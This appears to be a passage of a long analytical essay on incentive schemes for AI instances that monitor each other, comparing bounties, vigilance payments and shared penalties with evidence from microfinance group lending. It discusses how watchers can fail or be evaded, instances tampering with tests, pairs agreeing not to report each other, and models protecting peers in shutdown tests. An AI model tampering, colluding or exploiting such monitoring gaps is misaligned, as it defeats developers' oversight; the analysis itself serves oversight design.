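Suppose that training has produced a watcher that maximises its average score, and that the developer audits every report. (Auditing only some of them would change the amounts.) Let q be the probability, on the watcher's evidence, that an accusation is true. Reporting earns R with probability q and costs F with probability 1 − q, so its average payoff is

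qR − (1 − q)F.

Silence earns nothing if the developer never discovers the violation. The watcher therefore reports when

q ≥ F / (R + F).

With R = 40 and F = 20, the threshold is 20/60, or one third. Wang and colleagues derive the same formula for answering questions, with the reward fixed at 1. Doubling both amounts doesn't change the threshold, though a larger reward may be needed to outweigh a bribe.

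Penalizing a watcher when the developer later discovers that it stayed silent lowers the threshold slightly. A silent watcher loses an average of q × d × M, or 5q points in the example, so it reports when q is at least F / (R + F + dM), which is 20/65, or about 31%. The effect is small because the developer discovers only a tenth of unreported violations. The calculations below omit this penalty unless noted.

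The developer can set the threshold to suit its own costs. If an audit costs a third of what confirming a violation is worth to the developer, an accusation is worth checking when it has at least a one-in-three chance of being true. If audits cost a larger share of that value, the developer should raise the penalty, F. For example, a threshold of 75% would require a penalty of 120 with the reward still at 40.

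### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 5% of tasks contain a violation, and the watcher notices 80% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the 50 with violations produce 40 true alarms on average, and the 950 clean ones produce 47.5 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore 40/87.5, or about 0.457.

More than half the alarms are false, even though the watcher is honest and fairly accurate, because there are 19 clean tasks for every violation. At q = 0.457, the watcher reports its alarms when the threshold is one third. Raising F to 40 moves the threshold to one half, so the watcher stays silent. The table shows what a watcher would earn from 1,000 tasks under three strategies.

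| Penalty F, with R = 40 | Report nothing | Report every alarm | Accuse on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 650 | −17,000 |
| 40 | 0 | −300 | −36,000 |

With no penalty, the watcher earns most by accusing everyone, since that also catches the 10 violations it failed to notice. A small penalty prevents this. When the watcher sees nothing suspicious, the chance of a violation is only about 1%, so any F above roughly 0.45 makes a baseless accusation unprofitable on average. Honest alarms remain profitable until F reaches about 33.7. The developer can therefore choose F from a wide range if it knows roughly how accurate its watchers are.

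No payment will make the watcher report the 10 violations it can't recognise. *Governing AI Agents* observes that an AI agent's failures often come from a lack of competence, which payment can't correct, rather than a lack of motivation. Better instructions might help more. If they halved the rate of false alarms, an alarm would be true 63% of the time, and the watcher would report it even with F at 40.

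Since models often ignore penalties in their instructions, the developer could ask the watcher only for the probability q and apply the threshold itself. Wang and colleagues did this with models' stated confidence on the hard exam, and it raised the scores of all ten models. Moon found that a similar method, which converts a model's self-assessments to probabilities, worked less well when the conversion came from a different set of questions, so a developer would have to work out the conversion from audits of its own tasks.

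The payment scheme would also need to reward accurate probabilities. One way is to deduct points in proportion to the squared error. Suppose the watcher believes an accusation has probability q of being true but reports p. The error is 1 − p if the accusation is true and p if it is false, so the expected deduction is proportional to q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so the watcher does best by reporting its real estimate. The developer has to audit some low estimates as well as high ones, or a watcher could avoid all deductions by always reporting a probability too low to trigger an audit.

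### Paying for catches or for vigilance

The reward R is a bounty, which the watcher earns only by catching a violation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving agents such bounties once a human or automated overseer has verified their accusations. It also proposes dedicated observers that earn their whole reward by detecting collusion. But successful watchers leave fewer violations to catch, which reduces what they can earn.

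If the watcher reports every alarm, the developer learns of 82% of violations, counting those it finds itself. An instance that tampers then loses an average of 26 points, and instances that respond to this will mostly stop. Suppose violations fall from 5% of tasks to 1%. 1,000 tasks then produce 8 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only 14% of alarms are true. With F at 20, a watcher that reported every alarm would lose 670 points, so it does better to report nothing. Even a watcher that never raised a false alarm would earn 320 points, down from 1,600, and that might not make up for the effort of reading the logs.

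The watchers stop reporting when violations fall below about 3% of tasks, and the offenders start tampering again when the watchers report fewer than about 28% of their alarms, because tampering then benefits them. Instances that kept adjusting to each other would tend to fluctuate around those two values, so the bounty would never eliminate tampering.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) found a related problem in a mathematical model of companies that audit AI developers. Auditors in the model choose between thorough and cheap auditing. Thorough auditing costs 1 unit more and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time, while cheap auditing never detects it. Developers see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to be safe. The government can't tell the two kinds apart, so it must choose a payment that makes thorough auditing worthwhile. One option is a bounty of 1.2 for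 each unsafe developer caught. The other, which they call a *vigilant incentive*, pays 1.2 to every auditor but takes it back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour.

| What the AI company does | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: cheap auditor | Vigilant incentive: thorough auditor | Vigilant incentive: cheap auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always acts unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
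| Acts safely only under a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, a thorough auditor deters the company from unsafe behaviour and so never earns a bounty. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough auditor keeps its payment, while a less thorough one loses it when the company's unsafe behaviour is discovered. In simulations where auditors and companies copied their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect, but vigilant incentives made thorough auditing common. Adding a bounty to the vigilant incentive weakened it.

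A developer could similarly give a watcher a flat reward for reading logs and deduct points for proven misses. In the model, every miss comes to light, but in the example only a tenth do. Among 1,000 tasks with 50 violations, a watcher that reports nothing has an average of 5 proven misses and loses 250 points, while one that reports every alarm has an average of 1 and loses 50. Careful watching therefore saves the watcher 200 points, or 0.2 per task. If violations fall to 1% of tasks, it saves only 0.04 per task.

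Vigilant incentives also depend on companies knowing which auditors are thorough. A careless auditor then attracts unsafe behaviour and is exposed when it misses the violations. An AI instance may not know how carefully its watcher reads. If most watchers are careful, instances may behave well even under a careless one, which could then collect the flat payment for a long time without a violation to miss. Planting violations that the developer already knows about would make carelessness easier to discover.

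The auditing model also leaves out false accusations. A watcher that loses points only for misses would accuse everyone to be safe, so the developer still needs the penalty F for false accusations. But without a reward for confirmed reports, a penalty of 20 would suppress honest alarms, because the watcher would report only when q, the chance that the alarm is true, was at least 80%. F would have to fall to about 4 before the watcher reported an alarm with a 46% chance of being true.

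Combining the two is probably safer, with a flat payment for reading the logs, a penalty for proven misses, and R and F for each report. Bova et al found that a bounty weakened the vigilant incentive, but their auditors never had to decide whether an uncertain alarm was worth reporting. The developer would also need to lower F as violations became rarer. If violations occurred in 1% of tasks and R stayed at 40, F would have to fall below about 6.5 for the watcher to report its alarms, and the developer would audit about seven reports for each violation it confirmed. Alternatively, the developer could have the watcher recheck each alarm before reporting it. If that cut false alarms to 1% of clean tasks without losing any true ones, an alarm would be true 45% of the time, and the watcher would report its alarms even with F at the original 20.

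## Choosing which instances watch which

The reward and penalty calculations used a watcher that notices 80% of violations. How much a real watcher notices depends partly on what it and the instance it watches have in common, such as files, instructions or weights. The developer controls this overlap if it pairs the instances itself. It could also let them choose their own partners, as many group lenders let borrowers do.

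### How borrowers sort themselves

In *peer screening*, group members use what they know about each other to keep bad risks out of the group. The economist Maitreesh Ghatak showed that joint liability can lead to peer screening even if borrowers tell the lender nothing about each other. Ghatak and Guinnane set out a simple version of the model.

A safe borrower's project succeeds with probability p_a, and a risky borrower's with a lower probability, p_b. Borrowers whose projects succeed repay an amount r, plus a further amount c if their partner's project fails. Borrowers whose projects fail pay nothing. If a successful project earns Y_i for a borrower of type i, that borrower's average payoff with a partner of type j is

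p_i(Y_i − r) − p_i(1 − p_j)c.

Everyone prefers a safe partner, who is less likely to leave them owing c. But a safe borrower gains more from having one than a risky borrower does:

p_a(p_a − p_b)c > p_b(p_a − p_b)c.

The two sides differ only in the borrower's own chance of success. Safe borrowers succeed more often, so they more often have to pay when a partner fails.

If c is 20, a safe borrower from the earlier example, who repays nine times in ten, gains 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4 from having a safe partner instead of a risky one. A risky borrower, who repays six times in ten, gains 0.6 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.6. A risky borrower might offer a safe one free labour to become partners, but would offer at most 3.6 worth, and the safe borrower would want at least 5.4. Safe borrowers therefore pair with each other, which leaves the risky ones to do the same.

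The lender can then tell the pairs apart by offering two loans, one with joint liability and a more expensive one without it. Members of a safe pair would pay at most 2 more to avoid joint liability, because their partners fail one time in ten. Members of a risky pair would pay up to 8 more, because their partners fail four times in ten. If the lender charges 5 more for the loan without joint liability, safe pairs choose the loan with joint liability and risky pairs choose the one without it.

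Charging each type of borrower its full cost is harder. In the earlier example, the lender needed about 122 from each safe borrower who succeeded and 183 from each risky one. With prices that far apart, the lender would have to set c at about 204 to keep risky pairs from taking the safe borrowers' loan. That is twice the 102 that safe borrowers would then owe on their own loans, and few poor borrowers could pay it. A developer can deduct any number of points, but deductions matter only to an instance that responds to points.

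The model also assumes that borrowers know each other's types, choose their partners freely, and fail independently of one another. Each assumption is doubtful for AI instances, and field trials raise doubts about the first even among people.

### Field tests in Peru and South Africa

FINCA-Peru, a lender in the Andean town of Ayacucho, put applicants on a list and formed a group whenever the list reached 30 names. Karlan (2007) points out in *Social Connections and Group Banking* that this placed some borrowers among neighbours and others among strangers more or less by chance. Borrowers had not screened each other, so any benefit from close ties had to come from what members did after the group formed.

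Karlan studied 616 borrowers who had joined without an invitation from a member. About 20% of them defaulted on some part of their first loan. An increase from 6% to 32% in the share of founding members living within ten minutes' walk of a borrower reduced the probability of default by 7.2 percentage points. A comparable rise in cultural similarity, which Karlan scored from language, dress and hairstyle, reduced it by 3.9 points. Average distance to the whole group had no clear effect, probably because members who live far away do little monitoring.

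Karlan also asked 459 members what they knew about people who had recently left or defaulted. When members remembered a defaulter, they knew about the default only 39% of the time. When they believed someone had left in default, they were right 64% of the time. Members who had known the person beforehand, or had visited her business, were much better informed. So the typical member fell far short of the example's 80%, but her accusations would have been worth checking.

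Defaulters with close ties to the group were also more likely to keep their place in it. This could be favouritism, or their neighbours may have known they had suffered a real misfortune. Interviews support the second explanation. In 38 of 44 cases where a defaulter stayed, at least one other member described a misfortune or said the defaulter had explained herself to the group. A developer would have the same difficulty telling a lenient watcher from a well-informed one.

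The Peruvian study could not test whether people choose good partners. In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) designed an experiment with a South African lender to separate the choice of partner from pressure applied afterwards. The lender offered borrowers 100 rand, about $12, for referring a friend. Some would earn it if the friend got a loan, and others only if the friend repaid the loan. The promise of a bonus for repayment gave referrers a reason to pick someone reliable.

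After approving a friend's loan, the lender changed the terms without warning for half the referrers in each group. It paid the bonus at once to those who had been promised it on repayment, so they no longer had a financial reason to press the friend to repay. It offered those who had already earned the bonus for approval another 100 rand if the friend repaid. Friends returned 430 of the 4,408 referral cards, and 245 of those friends got loans. The table shows the share of those loans that the lender eventually wrote off.

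| Incentive after approval | Originally promised a bonus for approval | Originally promised a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No further reason to press for repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus if the friend repays | 4.7% | 9.2% |

A bonus that depended on repayment reduced write-offs by about ten percentage points, regardless of what the lender had first promised. Giving referrers a reason to choose carefully did not reduce write-offs at all, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Referrers did seem to try to choose well, since those who expected a bonus for repayment recommended fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. They may have known little about their friends' reliability, or nothing beyond what the lender's credit scores already showed.

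The experiment gives a developer more reason to reward watchers for what they do after pairing than to let instances pick their partners. Like the South African lender, a developer has its own records, including how often each model has cheated on each kind of task. Letting instances choose would help only if they had information that isn't in those records.

### What instances could sort by

In Ghatak's inequality, the value of a safe partner depends on p_a − p_b, the difference between the two types. Copies of one model with the same instructions and similar tasks are about equally likely to break a rule, so the difference is close to zero and an instance has no reason to prefer one copy over another.

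Copies can still differ in their tasks, their contexts or their fine-tuning (further training for a particular job). In the Hugging Face attack, an instance with an impossible task had more reason to cheat than one that expected to pass. In DeepMind's mathematics swarm, some instances of a single model cheated and others reported cheating. But the developer already knows which instances it has fine-tuned and what tasks it has assigned. Most of the differences it doesn't know about develop during the work, after the instances would have chosen their partners. An instance could discover these differences by reading another's log, but by then the log may already contain a violation to report.

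The model also assumes that failures are unrelated, which is not true of instances. Anderson warns that many agents may share an environment, such as a single repository holding all of a company's code, and that something in it could make them all misbehave at once. Sharing files gives instances an advantage in watching each other, as living close together did for neighbours in Peru, but it would also expose a watcher to the same influence.

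### Whether models are lenient towards their own work

The simplest arrangement is to have an instance review what it has just done, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this works badly. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as code changes. They presented the action sometimes in a fresh context, as material from a user, and sometimes as the model's own earlier output.

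Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it was part of their own output. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files if the code was part of their own output. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Letting models reason longer before rating did not consistently help.

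The bias depended much more on where the action appeared than on whether the model knew who wrote it. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written some code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A developer can therefore avoid most of this problem by giving the log to a new instance of the same model. However, Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tests and did not study long tasks with many steps.

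A fresh context doesn't remove a model's preference for familiar work. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families judge pairs of answers. A family is a set of related models from one developer, such as Google's Gemma models. No model judged its own answers, yet judges in every family supported answers from related models more than judges from other families did, by an average of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges were compared on the same answers, so differences in answer quality don't explain the gap.

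Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Each word fragment in a relative's answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. The models were old and fairly small, and their judgments were unreliable for other reasons. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the judge's verdict in 55% of comparisons.

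Some newer models show similar favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and judges placed answers from their own family, including their own answers, an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges favoured their own answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for favouritism towards three models that had written answers and found none.

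Noticing a forbidden change to a test is more like making a pass-or-fail judgment than choosing the better of two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave related models too much credit on pass-or-fail judgments too. On coding problems, seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges had favouritism ratios between 0.94 and 1.41, where 1 means no favouritism, but GPT-5 scored 11.91. A ratio that high can arise when a judge hardly ever passes faulty code from unrelated models, so it doesn't show how much faulty code GPT-5 passed in total.

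Suppose that leniency towards relatives reduced the share of violations a watcher notices from 80% to 73%, a drop close to the average gap that Awuni and colleagues measured. In 1,000 tasks containing 50 violations, the watcher would miss an average of 3.5 more. That matters, but a shared misunderstanding of the rule could do more harm.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which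 suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent watchers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what such correlations mean for oversight. They call it *false agreement* when two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

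p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate of false agreement between two models has two parts. The first is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same mistakes. In tests on 15 models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgments it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular models mattered far more than whether they were related.

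These rates came from classifiers that read the models' internal activity rather than from written answers, and the claims were simple statements of fact. Still, the formula can be applied to the altered test. Suppose an instance wrongly concludes in 10% of cases that the rules permit changing the test. The table shows how often different watchers would make the same mistake and so fail to report the violation.

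| Watcher | How often it misreads the rule | Correlation with the offender's errors | Share of the offender's misreadings that it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical independent watcher | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 29% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 51% |

Switching to a watcher from a different model family helps if the new watcher is as accurate as the old one, but a more accurate watcher from the same family does better than either. A watcher from another family that often misreads the rule is the worst choice in the table. An exact copy of the offender would probably have a correlation above 0.36, since that figure comes from different models within a family. None of this applies when the offender knows it is breaking the rule, because the watcher then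 only needs to understand the rule correctly.

Adding watchers is an inefficient way to make up for shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes among k judges, k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391), gives 2.18 for the nine models. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote or better. On 29 of 1,000 items, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their votes would not have revealed the error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people overseeing such a system may mistake a shared error for confirmation.

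### Options and their costs

A new instance of the same model is the simplest watcher to set up because it needs no second system. It may follow the offender's reasoning easily because it would have reasoned the same way, but for the same reason it is likely to repeat the offender's honest mistakes. Asking the original instance to review itself would take less compute, since it has already processed the log, but the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured outweighs that saving.

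Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect the others. A different model from the same developer is fairly easy to arrange. Using another family may mean sending confidential code to a competitor or running a less accurate model in-house. Gradient Institute adds that diversity may somewhat reduce consistency and efficiency, and two families may also disagree about borderline cases, which would produce more false alarms. A monitor from another family might still protect a misbehaving model, since every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected another model.

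The measurements of shared errors suggest choosing watchers primarily by their accuracy on the developer's own tasks and secondarily by model family. A developer could use its most accurate model for routine watching and have a model from another family reread a random sample of the logs. The developer could then see whether the second model catches enough extra violations to justify its cost.

In fixed pairs, a watcher learns more about its partner's work over time, much as borrowers in Peru knew more about people whose businesses they had visited. But two instances that work together for a long time also have more opportunity to collude. Karlan warns against making groups entirely alike for a similar reason, and adds that members of such groups may find it harder to punish each other. Assigning watchers at random for each task avoids long pairings, but each new watcher has to read the background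 first.

Drawing watchers at random from all 1,000 coding instances would lose most of the advantage of using instances that work nearby. If only ten instances had the relevant files in their context, the draw would pick one of them 1% of the time. The developer could instead draw at random from those ten, but the choice would be somewhat more predictable, and all ten might have seen the same misleading file, so an occasional watcher from elsewhere would still be useful.

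Letting instances choose their own watchers would probably make monitoring worse. Borrowers in Ghatak's model avoid risky partners because a partner's failure costs them money. Without a shared penalty, an instance that planned to tamper would lose nothing by choosing a careless watcher, and it would be less likely to be reported. Assigning watchers prevents this but ignores whatever the instances know about each other. Karlan cites theoretical work showing that peer monitoring can reduce adverse selection even in randomly formed groups, so a developer can assign partners and still keep some of the benefits of a group.

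Letting watchers choose whom to watch is more promising, because the reward for confirmed reports gives them a reason to seek out likely offenders. With R at 40 and F at 20, a watcher that reports every alarm earns 650 points from 1,000 tasks if 5% contain violations, and 5,600 if 20% do. The developer could learn from its choices where it expects trouble. But watchers would neglect instances that looked honest, so the developer would have to randomly assign some watchers to those. It would also have to prevent two instances from choosing each other, because they could then agree not to report each other.

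## Setting a penalty that the whole group shares

A shared penalty would give an instance a reason to care how its partners behave. If every member of a group loses 20 points when the developer establishes a violation by one of them, each member benefits from keeping the others honest. But a watcher in the group also loses 20 points when the developer confirms its report. Lenders that hold a group of borrowers jointly liable largely avoid this problem, because they learn of a default whether or not a neighbour tells them.

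### What joint liability costs

In the contract that Stiglitz analyses, neighbours guarantee each other's loans, which makes their incomes vary more. If a farmer's project succeeds but the neighbour's fails, the farmer is worse off than without the guarantee. If both succeed, the farmer is better off, because the lender charges less interest.

Stiglitz proves that a small liability makes borrowers better off. When the liability is close to zero, the lower interest rate fully compensates for the added risk, and both neighbours will still choose the safe project with a larger loan than before. The harm from risk grows faster than the amount at stake, so the proof covers only small liabilities and supports only a small shared penalty.

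The added risk doesn't matter to an instance that maximizes its average score, but shared penalties also lower that average. Suppose each instance tampers on 5% of its tasks and the developer learns of 82% of violations, as it does when watchers report every alarm. An honest instance in a group of five then loses an average of 3.3 points per task to shared penalties. In a group of twenty it loses 15.6, which is more than the 15 points it earns by finishing a task. If the developer trains on these scores, the penalties lower the score for honest work as well as for tampering.

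### Why members have to act together

Ghatak and Guinnane show how much depends on Stiglitz's assumption that the two neighbours choose their projects together. In their model, a borrower who works harder is more likely to succeed. The effort needed to succeed with probability p costs her ½γp², where γ is a constant. If she succeeds, she repays her own loan, plus c if her partner fails.

The table applies the model to invented figures. The lender needs 100 back on average, a successful project earns 480, γ is 500, and the liability c is either 0 or 50.

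| Contract | Probability of success | Repayment on own loan |
|---|---|---|
| No joint liability | 65% | 153 |
| Joint liability, partners choose effort separately | 65% | 136 |
| Joint liability, partners choose effort together | 78% | 117 |

Joint liability alone doesn't change how hard the borrowers work. The lender charges less interest, but each successful borrower also pays an average of 17 for her partner's failures, so her average total payment is still 153. More projects succeed only when the partners agree to work harder, each for the other's benefit as well as her own.

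Such an agreement needs enforcement. A borrower who expected her partner to keep to it could reduce her own probability of success to 70% and gain about 1.5 from the easier work. If the partner could impose a punishment worth 15, a 10% chance of being caught would deter her. The partner would lose about 3 if she slacked, and so would be willing to spend up to that much on monitoring. Ghatak and Guinnane conclude that joint liability can raise repayment even when monitoring is costly, if neighbours can punish each other severely or watch each other cheaply.

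AI instances may be able to monitor each other with little effort, but they have few ways to punish each other. A villager who cheats a neighbour, by contrast, may lose friends, customers and informal loans. Letting the models in Teo's public-goods game fine each other slightly reduced their cooperation. The most serious sanction an instance has is to report another to the developer, and under a shared penalty the instance that reports is penalised too.

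A shared penalty also gives an instance little reason to monitor others unless someone reports violations. Suppose a watcher could cut another member's rate of tampering from 5% to 1% by reading its log and objecting. If the developer learned of 82% of violations, this would lower the watcher's expected penalty by 0.66 points per task. If nobody reported and the developer discovered only 10% of violations, the reduction would be 0.08 points.

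### Two jobs and the size of the group

Each group member has to do its own work and monitor the others. Conning (2005), in *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?*, models borrowers who need incentives to do both tasks well, since each takes effort. In this model, joint liability can be worthwhile even if borrowers know no more about each other than an outside monitor would. The advantage, which Conning calls incentive diversification, comes from making one person responsible for both tasks, and an outside monitor cannot reproduce it.

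Watching can also compete with an instance's own tasks. In the example, a watcher that reports every alarm earns 650 points from 1,000 tasks, or 0.65 per task, while it earns 15 for finishing one of its own. If reading a neighbour's log reduced its chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points, it would earn more by ignoring the log. The developer could give instances separate time and computing budgets for watching, so that they lose nothing on their own tasks.

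Stiglitz argues for small groups. In a large group, each member would rather someone else do the monitoring and take on the ill will that comes from reporting. Each member may also lose too little from any one default to bother monitoring. The second problem disappears if every member loses the full 20 points regardless of the group's size, but then honest members of large groups lose more, as in the group of twenty.

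Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, also finds reasons to keep teams small. In the model, each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share of the team's measured output. The agents dislike uncertain pay, and the variance of the measurement error grows more than proportionally with the number of agents. If the variance is proportional to the square of team size and a change in measurement quadruples it at every size, the designer should halve the team and leave each agent's share unchanged.

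Ray then adds a supervisor, also an AI agent, that can reduce the measurement error by monitoring more carefully. The designer can't see how carefully it monitors, so the supervisor also needs a share of the team's output. With eight identical workers, its share should be twice as large as each worker's. The supervisor monitors only to make its own pay less variable, but this benefits all the workers by making their pay less variable too.

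These results depend on agents disliking risk. A supervisor that cared only about its average score would not monitor at all, and the model would then set no limit on team size. Ray suggests that agents might dislike risk, because a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. The model also leaves out rule-breaking and reports. It is still a useful warning that a group's score becomes a poor measure of each member's conduct as the group grows.

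### Removing joint liability in the Philippines

In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) tested what happens when a lender removes joint liability but keeps the rest of group lending. The Green Bank of Caraga lent to women with small businesses on the island of Leyte. The borrowers belonged to centres that typically began with 15 to 30 members, divided into groups of five. If a woman could not pay, the other four in her group were liable first, then the whole centre.

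The researchers chose 80 of the bank's 169 centres at random and converted them to individual liability in three waves between August 2004 and May 2005. Members still met every week and paid in front of each other, but no longer had to cover anyone else's debt. The bank had not warned them of the change. No group objected, and the researchers often saw members clap at the announcement.

Default did not rise over the next 34 months. On average, borrowers had about 0.2% of their balance unpaid at the due date, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 0.1 percentage points from the conversion. Default also didn't rise on loans that members already had when the bank converted their centre. The bank had made those loans under joint liability, so smaller loans or a different choice of borrowers can't explain that result.

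Members did seem to monitor less. When women who had joined converted centres were asked how many payments another member had missed in three months, their errors were about a quarter of a payment larger on average. They were also six percentage points less accurate at predicting who would miss a payment next. This may be partly because nobody was asking them to cover missed payments, which is one way members learn about them. They repaid just as well despite knowing less about each other.

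The average hides a difference between borrowers. Those with weak ties to their centre, measured for example by family relationships and buying from each other, were more likely to default after the conversion than similar borrowers who kept joint liability. Giné and Karlan suggest that people with few ties lose less from the shame of a public default. This is a reason for caution about AI instances, which usually have no lasting relationships to protect.

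Joint liability also had drawbacks that default rates don't measure. Centres that switched to individual liability attracted more members and were about 14 percentage points less likely to dissolve. Their new members had trouble making payments less often than new members elsewhere, which suggests that some reliable borrowers had stayed away because they didn't want to pay for others. Instances can't stay away from a group, but the most reliable ones would lose points for other members' failures.

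Giné and Karlan ran a second trial in 124 villages where the bank had not yet lent. They assigned 43 villages to joint liability, 41 to individual liability and 40 to joint liability for the first loan only. Repayment was again about the same in all three groups. But the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages. Its loan officers were less willing to open them without joint liability, because in some areas they did not want to lend without guarantors. The officers may have avoided the villages where individual liability would have failed.

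In the new villages, officers also spent about 90 minutes more each week collecting repayments at a centre with individual liability than at one with joint liability, but the converted centres needed no extra time. Extra work of this kind would matter more to a developer that is short of human readers than it did to the bank.

### Mongolia and the games in Peru

In the Philippines, the weekly meetings may have kept up repayment without joint liability. *Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial in rural Mongolia that compared the two kinds of loan without such meetings. It followed 1,148 poor women in 40 villages. The villages were on average 116 kilometres from the nearest provincial centre, where the bank had its loan officers. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the researchers randomly assigned three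 villages in each of five provinces to group loans, three to individual loans and two to no loans.

After 18 months, the researchers found no significant difference in repayment between group and individual loans. In villages with group loans, women became more likely to own a business than women in villages without loans, and their households ate more fruit, vegetables and dairy products. Individual loans had no clear effect on business ownership or diet. Women with group loans also gave less money to relatives and friends, while women with individual loans gave more.

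Attanasio and colleagues suggest that joint liability made borrowers more disciplined about investing the money. If so, it changed behaviour that the bank could not see in its repayment records. That would encourage a developer, whose main concern is behaviour it can't see. The evidence is indirect, though, since women in both kinds of village spent about half the credit on their households, and neither kind of loan clearly raised income.

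Laboratory games are less realistic but can isolate one feature of a contract at a time. *Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) reports ten such games in urban Peru, in which participants chose between safer and riskier investments. The prospect of losing future loans strongly reduced risk-taking, even without groups. Group lending increased risk-taking, especially among borrowers who were otherwise cautious. The increase was smaller when participants chose their own groups.

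Joint liability can encourage risk-taking because it also works as insurance. A borrower whose partner will cover a loss can gamble at the partner's expense, and in experiments in Peru the most cautious participants bore most of the cost. Attanasio and colleagues describe similar experiments in which the problem shrank when partners had to approve each other's projects in advance. A developer could copy this rule by requiring a second instance to approve any change to a test before it takes effect.

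The insurance problem would be severe if a developer divided the offender's penalty among the group. If five members split a 50-point penalty equally, the offender loses only 10 points. Tampering gains it 15, so it would still gain 5 points overall even if the developer caught it every time. The developer therefore has to impose the shared penalty in addition to the offender's own.

### Meetings without liability

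Joint liability can also turn one default into two. Suppose two partners each owe 100, and each values access to future loans at 150. Either would repay her own 100 to keep that access. If one can't pay, the other must pay 200 or lose access anyway, so she pays nothing. Giné and Karlan describe a case in India where a Muslim organisation issued a religious ruling against repaying microfinance loans. In 80% of borrowing groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, compared with 20% of neighbourhoods. This suggests that liability within the groups, and not just local opinion, spread the defaults.

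Something similar could happen among instances if the developer applied the shared penalty only once. After the first discovered violation, the other members would already have lost their 20 points, so they would have less to lose by tampering themselves. Applying the penalty for each violation would avoid this, but honest members would lose more points.

De Quidt and colleagues argue that groups can keep the benefit of mutual help without this drawback. In their model, borrowers with individual loans help a friend who can't pay, because refusing would end a valuable friendship. A borrower who can afford only her own debt pays it and keeps her access to credit, whereas under joint liability she would lose that access unless she paid both debts.

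The value of the friendship determines which contract is better. In simulations by De Quidt and colleagues, when a friendship was worth 10% of a loan, borrowers were 32.4% worse off under individual liability with voluntary help than under joint liability. At 50%, they were 5% worse off under joint liability. Regular meetings may help build such friendships. The paper cites a study in which borrowers with individual loans who met more often formed closer ties and later repaid more reliably.

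The advantage of joint liability also disappears in the simulations when borrowers' incomes rise and fall together, because partners then fail at the same time and can't rescue each other. Stiglitz had expected such correlation to strengthen the case for peer monitoring, but his model is about preventing reckless choices, whereas the simulations are about repaying debts after bad luck. The developer's aim is closer to preventing reckless choices, but errors that AI instances share would still make whole groups lose points at once without any instance having chosen to cheat.

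A developer can imitate the borrowers' meetings without a shared penalty, by letting instances read each other's logs and discuss each other's changes, but it can't easily imitate the borrowers' friendship. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz shutdown tests, models did show something like loyalty, but it led them to protect a peer rather than correct it. Shielding an offender doesn't help the developer the way paying a friend's debt helps the lender.

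### Why a shared penalty can silence a watcher

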